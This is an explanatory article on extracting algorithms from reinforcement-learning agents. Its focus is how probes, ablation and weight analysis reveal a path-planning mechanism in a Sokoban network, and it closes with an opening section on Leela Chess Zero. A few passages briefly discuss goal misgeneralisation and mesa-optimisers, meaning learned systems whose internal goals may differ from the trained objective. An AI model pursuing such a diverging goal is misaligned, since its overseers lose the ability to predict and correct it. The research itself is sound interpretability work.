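# Extracting simple algorithms from networks trained by reinforcement learning

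## What it means to extract an algorithm from a trained agent

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts in a task environment, such as a game or maze, receives a numerical reward when it does well, and gradually changes to collect more reward. Today the system is usually a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose constants, called weights, are set during training. No programmer writes the rule that the trained network uses to choose its actions. Extracting an algorithm from the network means recovering that rule, or a good part of it, in a form that a person can read, such as a few sentences, a table of states or a page of code.

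Extraction may succeed because training sometimes produces a compact procedure. A network trained on thousands of puzzles from one game may run a kind of route search, intertwined with parts that suit only that game.

### Reinforcement learning in a corridor

An agent is a system that observes an environment and chooses actions in it. In a simple example, the agent stands in a corridor of 7 squares, numbered from left to right, and can step left or right. The goal is on another square. Reaching it gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and there is no other reward. The agent's policy maps what it has observed to its choice of action. Here the agent observes two numbers, its own square and the goal's, so its policy can be written as a list that gives "left" or "right" for each pair of numbers.

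Rewards tend to arrive late, and a training method needs some way to credit the early moves that led to them. Many methods use a value function for this, an estimate of the reward still to come from a given state. In the standard form, which Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out, the value of a state s is

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

the expected sum of future rewards if the agent follows its policy from s onwards. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward a little for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the goal on square 7 and an agent that walks straight there, square 6 has the value 1, square 5 has 0.9, square 4 has 0.81, and square 1 has 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The values rise towards the goal, and an agent that compares neighbouring squares need only step uphill. If γ is 1 the slope disappears, since every square leads to the goal eventually.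 The overview makes this point with an even smaller world of 5 states.

Training methods differ in whether they give the agent a transition model, which specifies which state follows from which action. In the corridor, this model is small: "right" adds one to the agent's square number, "left" subtracts one, and the end walls block movement. Model-based training learns the transitions and rewards explicitly and computes a policy from them, often by lookahead search, which tries sequences of moves inside the model before the agent makes one in the world. Model-free training adjusts the policy or the value function directly from experience, without requiring the network to predict what happens next.

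These names describe the training method, and the trained network can contain structure that the method didn't require. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analysed an agent that had learnt the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban by model-free training, and found parts of a transition model in its weights.

The corridor agent sees everything it needs at every step, but a robot in a maze sees only the stretch of wall in front of it. The same view of a door may occur in several places that require different turns. A common remedy is a recurrent network, which has a memory called the hidden state, a set of numbers carried from one step to the next. At each step the network computes a new hidden state from the new observation and the old hidden state, then uses it to choose an action. Training alone determines what the hidden state contains, whether a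 summary of past observations, a plan for future moves or some mixture of the two. A procedure that runs over several steps has to store its intermediate results somewhere, so the hidden state is an obvious place to look for such a procedure.

### Two rules that earn the same reward

Suppose that during training the goal always sits at the right end of the corridor. The agent can start on any of the other 6 squares, so training covers 6 agent-goal pairs. The rules "always go right" and "step towards the goal" both give the correct move on all 6, so both earn the full reward, and more training in the same corridor will not change that.

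If the goal can move, there are 7 × 6 = 42 pairs of positions in which the agent and goal occupy different squares. "Step towards the goal" is correct on all 42, while "always go right" is correct only on the 21 in which the goal is to the agent's right. On the other 21, the agent walks to the end wall and stays there.

The ambiguity extends far beyond two rules. A policy that fixes one move for each of the 42 pairs makes 42 binary choices, and the training reward determines only 6 of them. That leaves 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, policies with a perfect training record. Most are arbitrary combinations of moves that a network is unlikely to learn, but the network's architecture and the learning process must rule them out, because the reward does not. Agents trained in real games have shown the same ambiguity. In new situations, some of them competently pursued a goal that had only coincided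 with the rewarded one, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation.

In a corridor, 42 trials of moving the goal and watching the agent are enough to tell the candidate algorithms apart. In a game with more positions than anyone can try, observed behaviour covers only a small part of the policy, but the network's internals might still distinguish the candidates. A network that steps towards the goal has to compute which side the goal is on and use the result to choose its move, while a network that always goes right doesn't need this computation.

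### Four tools for looking inside

The field of mechanistic interpretability studies such internals. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes its aim as identifying the mechanisms ("features, circuits, and learned algorithms") that give rise to a network's behaviour. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and a circuit is a group of connected parts that computes something from features. Researchers work with the network's weights, which stay fixed after training, and its activations, the numbers the weights produce on a particular input.

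A probe is a small classifier trained to read a given quantity from a network's activations. For the corridor, a researcher would run the network on many pairs with varied goal positions, record the activations, and train the probe to classify whether the goal lies to the left or the right. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. The goal's square is part of the input, and an always-right network may well carry that number through some of its layers before discarding it. Still, probes take little compute and often work. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, described them to 80,000 Hours as "really simple, really boring" and called himself a convert.

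Ablation means removing or zeroing part of a network to see what depends on it. If a researcher zeroes the activations that carry the goal's position and the agent's moves stay the same across all 42 pairs, those activations probably play no part in the choice. But this inference can be wrong, because other parts of the network can compensate for the missing one and make an important component seem unimportant. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a position statement by Nanda's team, lists this "self-repair" among the field's obstacles.

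Activation patching copies activations from one run of a network into another to test what they cause. For example, the agent is on square 4 in two runs, with the goal on square 1 in the first and on square 7 in the second. The researcher copies the activations suspected of representing the goal from the first run into the second. If the agent then steps left, the copied activations carry the goal's position to the choice of action. If it still steps right, either the suspected activations do not do this or the researcher copied the wrong ones.

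A related intervention pushes activations along a direction that a probe has found. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, did this with two networks built to simulate the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Linear probes recovered object positions and scores from the activations, and more flexible probes did only slightly better. Shifting the hidden states along the probes' directions changed the networks' predictions correspondingly. This is evidence that the networks use the information, which probes alone cannot show.

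These three tools need a guess about what to look for. A sparse autoencoder can help a researcher form one. It rewrites activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary, and the researcher then inspects the inputs on which each feature is active. In the corridor, one feature might be active exactly when the goal is to the left. The rewriting is approximate and loses some of what the network computes. Nanda's team worked on sparse autoencoders for much of 2024 and came to think that they are good for finding unexpected things, but less effective than a purpose-built dataset when researchers already know what they want to study.

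### Procedure, rules and scaffolding

A trained agent may contain a general procedure that would also work outside the training environment. For example, "compare the two positions and step to shorten the distance" works in a corridor of any length. The agent may also contain a complete or partial transition model of its environment. It will almost certainly contain environment-specific scaffolding, the parts that serve only its training environment. Some scaffolding is necessary, such as the layers that turn a particular display's pixels into positions or a decision into the right button press. Other scaffolding consists of shortcuts that work only in training, such as "always go right".

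In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) used a common model-free method to train an agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Crafter has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or mining a diamond. The agent receives a reward of 1 the first time it completes each achievement in an episode, plus 0.1 for gaining health and minus 0.1 for losing it. The researchers took recorded game states, altered one thing at a time, and compared the value function's estimates for the altered versions.

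In Crafter, only an agent with an iron pickaxe can mine a diamond. Naderi and colleagues made four versions of each state by varying whether a diamond was in view and whether the pickaxe was in the inventory. The value function gave the version with both the highest value in 95.61% of cases, compared with 25% expected from random ranking. For iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, the figure was 87.67%. A ripe plant, which the agent can eat for a reward, scored above an unripe one in 99.31% of cases. So the value function tracks several of the game's rules, although it was not explicitly trained to do so.

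The same value function also has a habit of using the inventory to judge how many achievements have already been rewarded, because the agent has no memory and cannot keep count. When the researchers swapped inventories between early and late moments of the game, the late-game inventory lowered the estimated value at both moments in 89.1% of the pairs. This is sensible during training, because a full inventory means that most of the rewards have already been collected. But an agent that started an episode with tools would still have nearly every reward ahead of it, and the value function would presumably rate its prospects as poor. The policy had a similar but stranger habit of walking into lava, which ended 69.0% of episodes. Dying this way carried no penalty under this reward scheme, whereas slowly losing health did. Adding a penalty of 2 for dying stopped this behavior.

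A value function that added one bonus for a diamond and another for a pickaxe would pass the diamond test without representing the rule that links them. The inventory result is evidence against this explanation, since extra items generally lower the value estimate. But both experiments change the network's inputs and read its output, so they don't show how the network computes the output from the inputs.

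### What an extracted algorithm has to satisfy

An extracted algorithm is a readable procedure meant to describe what a trained network computes. It should be short, predict the agent's behaviour, and match the network's internals. An algorithm that doesn't have to meet all three requirements is easy to find but useless. A full printout of the weights predicts all of the agent's behaviour and matches the internals, but it is too long for anyone to read. The rule "always go right" is short and predicts a goal-following agent perfectly as long as the goal is on the right, but it fails when the goal is moved. Correct predictions are therefore the strongest evidence for an algorithm when they cover situations that weren't used to find it.

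An algorithm can predict an agent's behaviour perfectly without matching what the network computes internally. For example, two different procedures could produce the same behaviour in the corridor. One subtracts the agent's position from the goal's and steps right if the result is positive, left if it is negative. The other uses a transition model to work out where each move would lead, then takes the move that leaves the agent closer to the goal. The two agree on all 42 pairs, so no experiment on behaviour in the corridor could distinguish them. But only the second plans one step ahead, and a network that ran it would have to represent the squares it might step to. The third requirement, faithfulness, is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes, beyond predicting its outputs, and testing for it takes considerable care.

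*General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a method for recovering a transition model from an agent's policy alone, so it works without access to the activations. Unlike a probe, it needs no labelled examples. Even when a probe succeeds, it can be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, the probe or the two together. However, if an agent has a good model but plans badly with it, its behaviour may not reveal the model, while a probe might find it.

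In practice the demands also conflict, because networks are untidy and each exception added for accuracy makes the description longer. Taufeeque and colleagues present their account of the Sokoban agent as partial, though it is one of the most detailed for any network of its complexity.

### Why people want one, and why agents are hard

An agent takes long sequences of actions, often in ways its designers did not anticipate, and tests can cover only some of the situations it will meet. Someone who knows the agent's algorithm can work out what it will do in untested situations, and can look for a shortcut like "always go right" before the goal moves and the shortcut fails. Extracting algorithms is also scientifically interesting because it can show what methods agents learn by trial and error when nobody specifies one.

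In a list of open problems in mechanistic interpretability, begun in 2022, Nanda argued for studying trained agents. The open questions included how far agents model their environments, how far they are bundles of learned heuristics, and whether they represent goals or form plans at all. Nanda thought that highly capable future systems would probably involve reinforcement learning, and that training them to find inventive ways to get reward was a likely source of dangerous behaviour. Much of the discussion of that danger was speculative, and hardly anyone had tried to reverse-engineer a trained agent, so Nanda thought even modest results would be informative.

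In the same list, Nanda warned that agents would probably be harder to interpret than other networks. An agent's choices determine which situations it meets next, so its training data change as it learns, whereas a classifier learns from a fixed set of examples. Many good strategies earn a reward only if the agent completes several steps, which makes it puzzling how training ever finds the first step. Nanda also expected agents to contain leftover machinery that had helped early in training but no longer did anything. He advised starting with the smallest network that could do the task, in a world with discrete states and actions, and mentally dividing the network into parts that read the input, parts that analyse it and parts that turn the result into an action. Nanda specialised in language models and offered all this as an outsider's guess.

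At the end of 2025 Nanda wrote in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the DeepMind team had stopped aiming to reverse-engineer whole networks and had turned to problems on which it could measure progress. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments and agentic behaviour, and that partial understanding had often been enough to be useful. The team did not call complete reverse-engineering hopeless, but now regards it as one bet among several and thinks it should be judged by its results on concrete tasks, like any other method.

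## A planning algorithm read out of a Sokoban agent

Taufeeque and colleagues found parts of a transition model in the weights of a Sokoban agent, a small network of a type that several groups have studied. In 2019 researchers reported that networks of this type behave as if they plan. Later work decoded the plans with probes and then traced how the weights build them.

### The game and the network

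In Sokoban, a player moves around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player pushes a box by walking into it, but cannot pull boxes or push two at once. A box pushed into a corner can never be moved again, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable many moves before this becomes apparent. In the version researchers have studied most closely, each level is a 10 × 10 grid with walls around the edge, four boxes and four targets. The agent receives a reward of 10 for finishing the level and 1 for each box it pushes onto a target. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

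In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used model-free training on a general-purpose recurrent network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). Earlier planning agents usually had an explicit transition model or an architecture that copied the structure of a search algorithm, but the DRC has neither. Its hidden state has the same layout as the board, with a list of numbers for every square. To update a square, a layer combines the numbers from the 3 × 3 block of squares around it, using small tables of weights called kernels. The kernels are the same for every square, so what the network learns about pushing a box in one corner applies everywhere on the board.

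The version called DRC(3,3) has three of these layers and runs through all of them three times before each move, for a total of nine layers of computation. Each run through the three layers is called a "tick". Each layer's hidden state has 32 channels, each a map of the board, so there are 96 maps in all. An encoder converts the picture of the board into input for the recurrent layers, and a conventional network reads the last layer's maps and produces a choice of move and an estimate of value.

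In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a DRC(3,3) with 1.29 million parameters for about 2 billion steps on 900,000 levels, and published it for others to study. The network solves 99.3% of the levels in the easiest test set, 76.6% of the medium ones and 42.8% of the hard ones.

### Signs of planning in the agent's behaviour

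Guez and colleagues looked for evidence of planning in their agent's behavior rather than its mechanism. A planner should cope with unfamiliar layouts, for instance, and their agent did. After training on levels with four boxes, its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. The performance of an earlier agent, designed to simulate future moves, had fallen by 34%.

A planner should also do better with more time, while a fixed table of positions and moves would not. The researchers gave the agent extra time by showing it the opening position repeatedly while its moves had no effect. Up to ten of these repetitions, which later studies call "thinking steps", raised the DRC's solve rate on medium levels by about 5%, while a simpler recurrent network did not improve. In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues trained, six thinking steps raised the solve rate from 76.6% to 81.3% on medium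 levels and by 6.9 percentage points on hard ones.

The extra thinking time seems to prevent greedy mistakes. In one level, the agent normally begins by pushing a box one square to the right, which stops a second box from reaching its target. With six thinking steps, it starts with a different box and solves the level. Across the levels that the agent solved only with thinking steps, it placed its first box about four steps too early without them.

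Without extra thinking time, the agent sometimes walks in a circle before it touches any box. *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), an account of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares this to "buying time". Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so training should remove the habit unless it increases the total reward. Taufeeque and colleagues collected 13,702 such cycles from medium levels and found that most began within the first five steps. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. The researchers also replaced individual cycles with the same number of thinking steps. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 steps, so the walking probably helped by giving it time to think.

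In another experiment, they retrained the network with an added "do nothing" action that carried a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller this penalty was, the more often the agent did nothing instead of walking in circles, while the total number of steps spent on both stayed roughly constant. Some circling persisted and may be accidental.

All this fits planning, but a collection of heuristics that improve with more computation could behave the same way. Whether the agent is planning depends on what its hidden state contains during those extra steps.

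### Decoding the plan with probes

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained their own DRC(3,3) and looked for plans inside it. By their definition, an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. The definition does not require an explicit transition model.

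They guessed that the network would store its plan square by square. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto a given square, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each had five possible answers, the four directions and "never". A linear probe that reads the 32 numbers at one square needs only 160 weights, too few to solve the puzzle by itself. Probes on the network's activations did far better than probes on the raw board. Letting a probe also read the neighbouring squares hardly helped, which suggests that the network keeps its plan for a square at that square's position in the hidden state.

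When the predictions were drawn on the board as arrows, they formed chains that linked boxes to targets. The chains grew from tick to tick, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often in several places at once. In some levels, a chain first followed an obvious but blocked route and was then replaced by a detour. Bush and colleagues likened this to bidirectional search, in which a program explores from both the start and the goal until the two explorations meet. At this stage, their evidence for the comparison came from looking at examples.

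Interventions gave evidence that the plans affect behaviour. The researchers built levels with a short and a long route, either for the agent to walk or for it to push a box along, and rotated and mirrored them to get 200 levels of each kind. They then added the probes' directions to the hidden state, marking the short route as "never" and pointing the first step along the long one. The agent took the long route in 90.1% to 98.8% of cases when walking and 56.2% to 80.6% when pushing a box, depending on the layer. Adding random vectors of similar size worked about 30% of the time for walking and 4.1% to 31.5% of the time for boxes.

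Taufeeque and colleagues ran similar probes at about the same time, but tested them on ordinary positions from the hard levels. Their box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. It also helped explain the pacing, because the decoded plan improved about 60% faster during cycles than at comparable moments in other episodes. Steering was harder here than in the purpose-built levels. Changing a box's planned direction changed its actual direction in 49.3% of cases on average, while changing the agent's own planned direction worked in only 7.1%. The paper gives best-case scores of 82.5% and 20.7%, which count a success if any of the three alternative directions works. Many failures were pushes that would have trapped a box against a wall.

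Networks with a different number of layers can also build plans. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) applied Bush and colleagues' probes for the agent's moves to other Sokoban networks. A two-layer network had less of its plan ready at the start than a deeper one, but it caught up over the next few moves and solved almost the same share of levels.

The probes did not establish which algorithm the network uses. Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They found no sign that the network held several plans at once or compared their values, and concluded, with low confidence, that it did not search in this sense. But the probe predicts only one direction per square, so it is poorly suited to detecting two competing plans.

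### Plans in single channels

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026), Taufeeque and colleagues found a simpler way to read the plan. They inspected all 96 channels of the network published in 2024 and saw that many could be read without a probe. In a "box right" channel, for example, a strong activation on a square means that the agent will push a box right from there. Some channels use negative values for this, and many are shifted by a square or two relative to the board, which may be why the pattern is easy to miss.

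The table lists the groups. The last column gives the share of tested moves in which the researchers could change the agent's action by editing that group's channels.

| Group | What a strong activation on a square means | Channels | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | A box will leave the square in the channel's direction | 20 | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | The agent will leave the square in the channel's direction | 10 | 53.2% |
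| Combined path | A mixture of two or more directions | 29 | – |
| Grid next action | The agent is here and will now move in the channel's direction | 4 | 98.9% |
| Pooled next action | The same, spread over the whole board | 4 | 99.7% |
| Entity | Usually a target, sometimes a box or the agent | 8 | – |
| No label | Unknown | 21 | – |

The 59 channels in the first three groups are the path channels, which together hold the plan. Some are short-term and cover roughly the next 10 steps, while others are long-term and cover 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both because two boxes may cross the same square in different directions. It stores the later push in a long-term channel and moves it to a short-term one once the earlier push is over.

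To test whether the plan is stored in these channels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the channels' memory by setting their previous values to zero at each step. The network then recomputed each erased channel from the current board and the other channels, so the channel could still respond to the board but couldn't carry a plan from one move to the next. Erasing all 59 path channels cut the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Because the larger number of path channels could explain part of that gap, the researchers also erased random sets of 37 path channels, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%. The stored plan is therefore concentrated in the path channels. The agent still solves a fair number of levels without it, presumably because nine layers of computation are enough to rebuild a short plan at every move.

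The intervention scores come from 10,000 moves and count an intervention as successful if any alternative action works, like the best-case scores of the earlier probes. For the agent's movement, the channels scored much higher than the probe (53.2% against 20.7%). For boxes, the difference is within the margins of error (86.3% against 82.5%). The researchers think the probes also put weight on channels that only correlate with the plan. The scores near 100% are weaker evidence of planning than they seem, because the next-action channels sit just before the output and changing them is almost the same as changing the move.

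### How the network builds a route

Once a channel has a meaning, the weights between channels become readable too. In a simplified form that the researchers derive, the new value of a channel at a square is

h = o × tanh(μ + i × j),

where μ is a constant and i, j and o are three numbers called gates. Each gate adds up contributions from the encoder, from the layer before it and from the same layer's previous state, then squashes the sum into a fixed range. Support for a move on one square can thus come from a neighbouring square, and a wall can cancel it. The formula treats the network's second memory, the cell state, as a constant. That is a sizeable simplification, since replacing the cell state with its average lowered performance by 21.3%.

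Taufeeque and colleagues built a level where a box sits on open floor with its target below it and to the right, then traced how the network processed the level. The agent can push the box down and then right, or right and then down, and neither route is better.

The encoder produces the first activations. Its two layers contain no nonlinear step, so the researchers could multiply them with the weights that follow to get 9 × 9 kernels that act directly on the picture of the board. These kernels respond to the colours of boxes, targets and the agent. They activate the "down" channel on a few squares from the box downwards and the "right" channel on a few squares from the box rightwards. They also work backwards from the target, activating the squares from which a push would bring a box closer. Both routes are already visible in the second tick of the first step, with similar activations on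 the box's own square.

Next, kernels between the path channels, which the researchers call plan extension kernels, lengthen these fragments. Pushing a box right moves it one square to the right, and the forward kernel of the "right" channels also carries activation one square to the right. The backward kernel carries it one square to the left, from the target towards the box. These kernels contain the change of position that each action causes, so they are part of the agent's transition model.

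A second set of extension kernels makes turns by passing activation from a channel for one direction to a channel for another. Their weights are smaller than the straight kernels' weights, so a path tends to continue straight until something blocks it. In the example, the path down from the box and the path back from the target meet at the lower left corner of a rectangle, and the other pair of paths meets at the upper right corner.

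On their own, the kernels would extend a path past the target or into a wall. The encoder's signals for boxes and other fixed features, along with channels that mark targets, add negative contributions at these places, which cancel the extension. In the same way, when a box reaches a new square, the encoder's response to it removes the part of the path that the agent has already completed.

The network now has two finished routes and must select one. On each square, the short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another while reinforcing themselves, so a small difference in activation grows until the weaker direction becomes inactive. The researchers call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. In the example, self-reinforcement is slightly stronger for "down" than for "right", so "down" wins on the box's square by the last tick of the second step. The extension kernels spread this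 outcome along the route and stabilise it. When the researchers zeroed the kernels connecting the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. The long-term channels do not take part in this competition, so a plan for later can stay active alongside a conflicting plan for now.

The agent still has to turn the plan for the box into its own next move. To push a box down, it must stand on the square above the box, so a kernel copies the "box down" path into an "agent down" channel, shifted up by one square. The agent channels have their own extension kernels, which find a path from the agent to the box. The grid-next-action channels pick out the direction at the agent's current square, the pooled channels spread that direction over the board, and the output network reads it from them.

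### Backing out of a dead end

Taufeeque and colleagues used a 20 × 20 level to study how the network abandons a path, which the level with two open routes never requires. In this level, the path growing backwards from the target reaches a junction where it can go straight on or turn. It goes straight on because the straight kernels are stronger, but further along it has to turn, and then it hits a wall.

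The wall square takes on a strong negative activation. The extension kernels carry negative values as well as positive ones, so the negative activation travels back along the path and weakens it as far as the junction. The alternative direction is then no longer suppressed there, and a new path grows from the junction and meets the one coming from the box. The same kernels therefore build and dismantle paths, and the network needs no separate record of junctions it might return to.

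To check this explanation, the researchers forced the activations around the wall to be positive, and the network's plan then went straight through the wall. They repeated the test on cases from 512 levels in which a planned move had lost more than half of its activation just after a neighbouring square turned negative. Making that square positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but in only 48.9% for short-term ones. The researchers note that negative values in the short-term channels are also used in the winner-takes-all competition and help to avoid trapping boxes. That is plausible, but they had not filtered out such cases, and the short-term result supports the backtracking account only weakly.

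### Larger boards and other networks

If the account is right, it should predict how the network behaves on boards it never saw in training. The recurrent layers can process a board of any size because they apply the same kernels at every square. But the output network, which holds about 0.8 million of the 1.29 million parameters, works only on boards of exactly 10 × 10 squares. In a 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a 135-parameter probe that chose the same move 77.9% of the time on medium levels. With the probe, the network solved 64 of 484 levels larger than 10 squares in both directions.

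On long winding levels, the network failed once the grid was larger than 15 × 15, no matter how many thinking steps it had. It failed because the activation in the path channels fades as the path gets longer, and the plan cannot grow beyond 10 to 15 squares. As a made-up example, if each extension passed on 90% of the activation, about a fifth (0.9¹⁵) would remain after 15 squares. Multiplying the kernels by 1.2 would raise 0.9 to 1.08, so the signal would no longer die out, and the squashing in the gates would keep it from growing without limit.

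Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that update the hidden state, with no further training. The network then solved winding levels of up to 25 × 25 and a 40 × 40 version of the level with the dead end. The paper gives the multiplier for the 40 × 40 level as 1.4 in its main text but 1.2 in the appendix, which describes the experiment in detail. The lower figure is probably right, because the appendix also shows the network at 1.4 stuck in a loop, unable to backtrack, with other activations changing chaotically. With either figure, a diagnosis made from the path channels led to a repair that worked far outside the training conditions. This is better evidence than another correct prediction on familiar boards, although the researchers also tried other ways of scaling the weights and chose this one because it worked best.

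An algorithm found in one network could be an accident of its random starting weights, so the researchers examined four more DRC(3,3) networks trained from different starting weights. They labelled channels automatically, by how well each predicted future moves, and found 21 to 28 box channels and 6 to 8 agent channels in each network. All four networks had short-term and long-term channels and extension kernels of the same shape. The paper also reports the winner-takes-all mechanism in all four, but the full pattern of weights only in "most" networks. The automatic labels agree only moderately with those made by hand, with a score of 73.7% for box and agent channels, where 100% is perfect. The replication covered channels and averaged kernels, but not the ablations or the dead-end test.

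In saved copies of the main network, the winner-takes-all pattern was already complete after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps, and later training only strengthened it. This fits the earlier finding that most of the benefit from thinking steps develops within the first 70 million training steps. Similarly, Bush and colleagues had found that their own agent gained reliably from thinking steps only once probes could decode its plans well.

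The same architecture can learn different procedures in different games. In a conference talk, Bush and colleagues reported that a DRC trained on Mini PacMan seems to plan only forwards. This may be because searching backwards suits Sokoban, where the targets don't move and a push is easy to trace in reverse, whereas the player in Mini PacMan has to collect all the food in a small maze while being chased by ghosts. But nobody has analysed the weights of the Mini PacMan network in comparable detail. Bush and colleagues also had preliminary evidence that a non-recurrent network learns to plan in Sokoban, refining the plan from layer to layer.

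### What the account leaves out

The most visible gap in this partial account is the 21 unlabelled channels, more than a fifth of the total. Taufeeque and colleagues describe them as not very useful, but erasing the memory of all 37 non-path channels, including these 21, lowered the solve rate by 10.5%. The test does not show how much of that drop was due to the unlabelled channels.

Some of the labelled channels are not well understood either. To check the labels, the researchers tried to reproduce each channel's activations with a linear formula, using simple yes-or-no features of the board and the agent's future moves. For box channels, the correlation between the reproduced and real activations was 66.4%, compared with 20.8% when they used the current board alone. This supports the claim that the channels hold plans. For the 29 combined-path channels, however, the correlation was 48.0%,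 not far above the 40.2% for unlabelled channels. The researchers regard these figures as lower bounds, because such a formula cannot capture activations that build up gradually. Still, the exact content of the combined-path channels, which make up almost half of the path channels, is unclear.

The clean picture of the extension kernels is also an average. Many individual kernels match the ideal pattern, but most differ from it, usually because the pattern is displaced or includes an extra square or two. A more exact description would have to list these irregularities, making it longer and harder to read. Another readable description might also fit the same tests.

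Parts of the agent's behaviour remain unexplained too. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, turns to a second box and then goes back to the first, which saves walking. The extracted algorithm doesn't specify when to switch. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can also make a different plan win even though it is no better. The algorithm explains how routes form and compete, but it may not predict the exact solution the agent will choose for a given level.

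### Is the agent a learned optimiser?

A mesa-optimiser is a trained system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term in 2019 because such a system's goal could differ from the one its designers trained it for. *Pacing Outside the Box* described the Sokoban agent as a mesa-optimiser in 2024, before anyone had worked out its mechanism. After reading the agent's weights, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that agentic mesa-optimisers do exist. They cite the agent's planning process and a learned value function that differs from the training reward.

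There is good evidence that the network plans. The 2024 study found no competing plans inside the network, but the later study found them, along with a mechanism that selects between them. The network generates partial routes, uses information about what pushes do, rejects routes that run into walls, and follows the one that remains. Intervention experiments support most of these steps.

The claim about a value function is harder to assess. A path channel's activation gives each square and direction a number, much like an estimate of how good it would be to push a box that way from there. Positive values spread from targets and negative values from obstacles, and the network selects the strongest value. But the training reward also subtracts 0.1 for every step, which an estimate of future reward would have to include. Ignoring discounting, a route of 13 squares should be worth about 0.6 less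 than a route of 7, but the path channels don't contain this difference.

The agent still usually takes the shorter route, which Taufeeque and colleagues attributed to timing. Kernels extend a path by one square at a time, so a short path normally connects the box to the target first, and the winner-takes-all mechanism then suppresses the alternatives. To separate length from timing, they set up a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares and inserted nearly complete versions of both into the hidden state. When each route was missing two squares, the network chose the longer one, which connected with a stronger activation. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter one. The choice depended on how soon and how strongly a path connected, not on its total length.

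This resembles the corridor agent, for which "always go right" and "step towards the goal" worked equally well during training. "Take the shorter route" and "take the route that connects first" nearly always agree when every path starts from scratch, but the planted hidden state made them disagree. The researchers conclude that the agent's internal values differ harmlessly from its reward. But the result could also be evidence that the network doesn't estimate the value of routes at all, and instead runs a race between them that happens to favour short ones. A single hand-built level isn't enough to decide between these interpretations. In slides for a talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues write more cautiously of "sort of a value function".

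The network does estimate value in a separate output, which training requires. The researchers suspect that this output counts the active squares in the path channels, which would give longer plans lower estimates. If so, the network has information about the length of its plan but does not use it to choose a route. The 2024 study also used a probe to look for a value attached to each plan and did not find one.

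How much the label "mesa-optimiser" matters depends on how flexible the agent's goal is. FAR.AI's work on Sokoban grew out of an earlier experiment with a maze-solving network. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* calls that network "technically a learned optimizer", since it can connect any two points, but considers its range of goals too limited to teach much about more capable systems. The Sokoban agent handles a harder problem with several interacting boxes, and its plans adapt to wherever the targets are. But its goal seems to lie in the kernels that start and stop paths at boxes and targets, and no experiment has found a separate goal that could be swapped without changing the planner. The agent is a mesa-optimiser if the term covers any learned system that builds candidate plans and selects among them by an internal criterion. The evidence so far doesn't show that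 it meets a stricter definition, which also requires comparing plans by how well they serve a represented goal.

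## Look-ahead in a chess network and what overrides it

In the Sokoban agent, the stored plan largely determines the next move. There is good evidence that the network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero also looks several moves ahead, but in thousands of positions it appears to find the winning move and then choose another.

### How Leela learns from a search

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) follows the design of AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself. Leela combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. The network's policy head gives a probability for every legal move, and its value head estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

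Each round of the search walks down the tree until it reaches a new position, which the network then evaluates. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, give the rule for choosing the path. At every position, the search follows the move with the highest score

Q + c × P × √T / (1 + N),

where Q is the average value of everything the search has seen after that move, P is the policy head's probability for it, N is the number of earlier visits to it, T is the number of visits to all moves from that position, and c is a weight. As a made-up example, take c = 1.7 and T = 100. A quiet move with P = 0.6, Q = 0.1 and 80 visits scores about 0.23. A sacrifice with P = 0.05, Q = 0.6 and 3 visits scores about 0.81, so the search examines the sacrifice next, although the policy head considered it unlikely.

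The search chooses the moves in the self-play games that provide the training data. Training then fits the policy head to the share of visits each move received and the value head to the result of the game. The network thus learns to predict in a single pass the outcome of a search over hundreds of positions, and it may have learnt to do some of that search itself. The version in the studies below learnt from games that an earlier network had produced. Unlike the Sokoban agent, the chess network was trained on the results of a search, but visit counts contain only the outcome and none of the steps, so it had to learn its own method of reaching the same answers.

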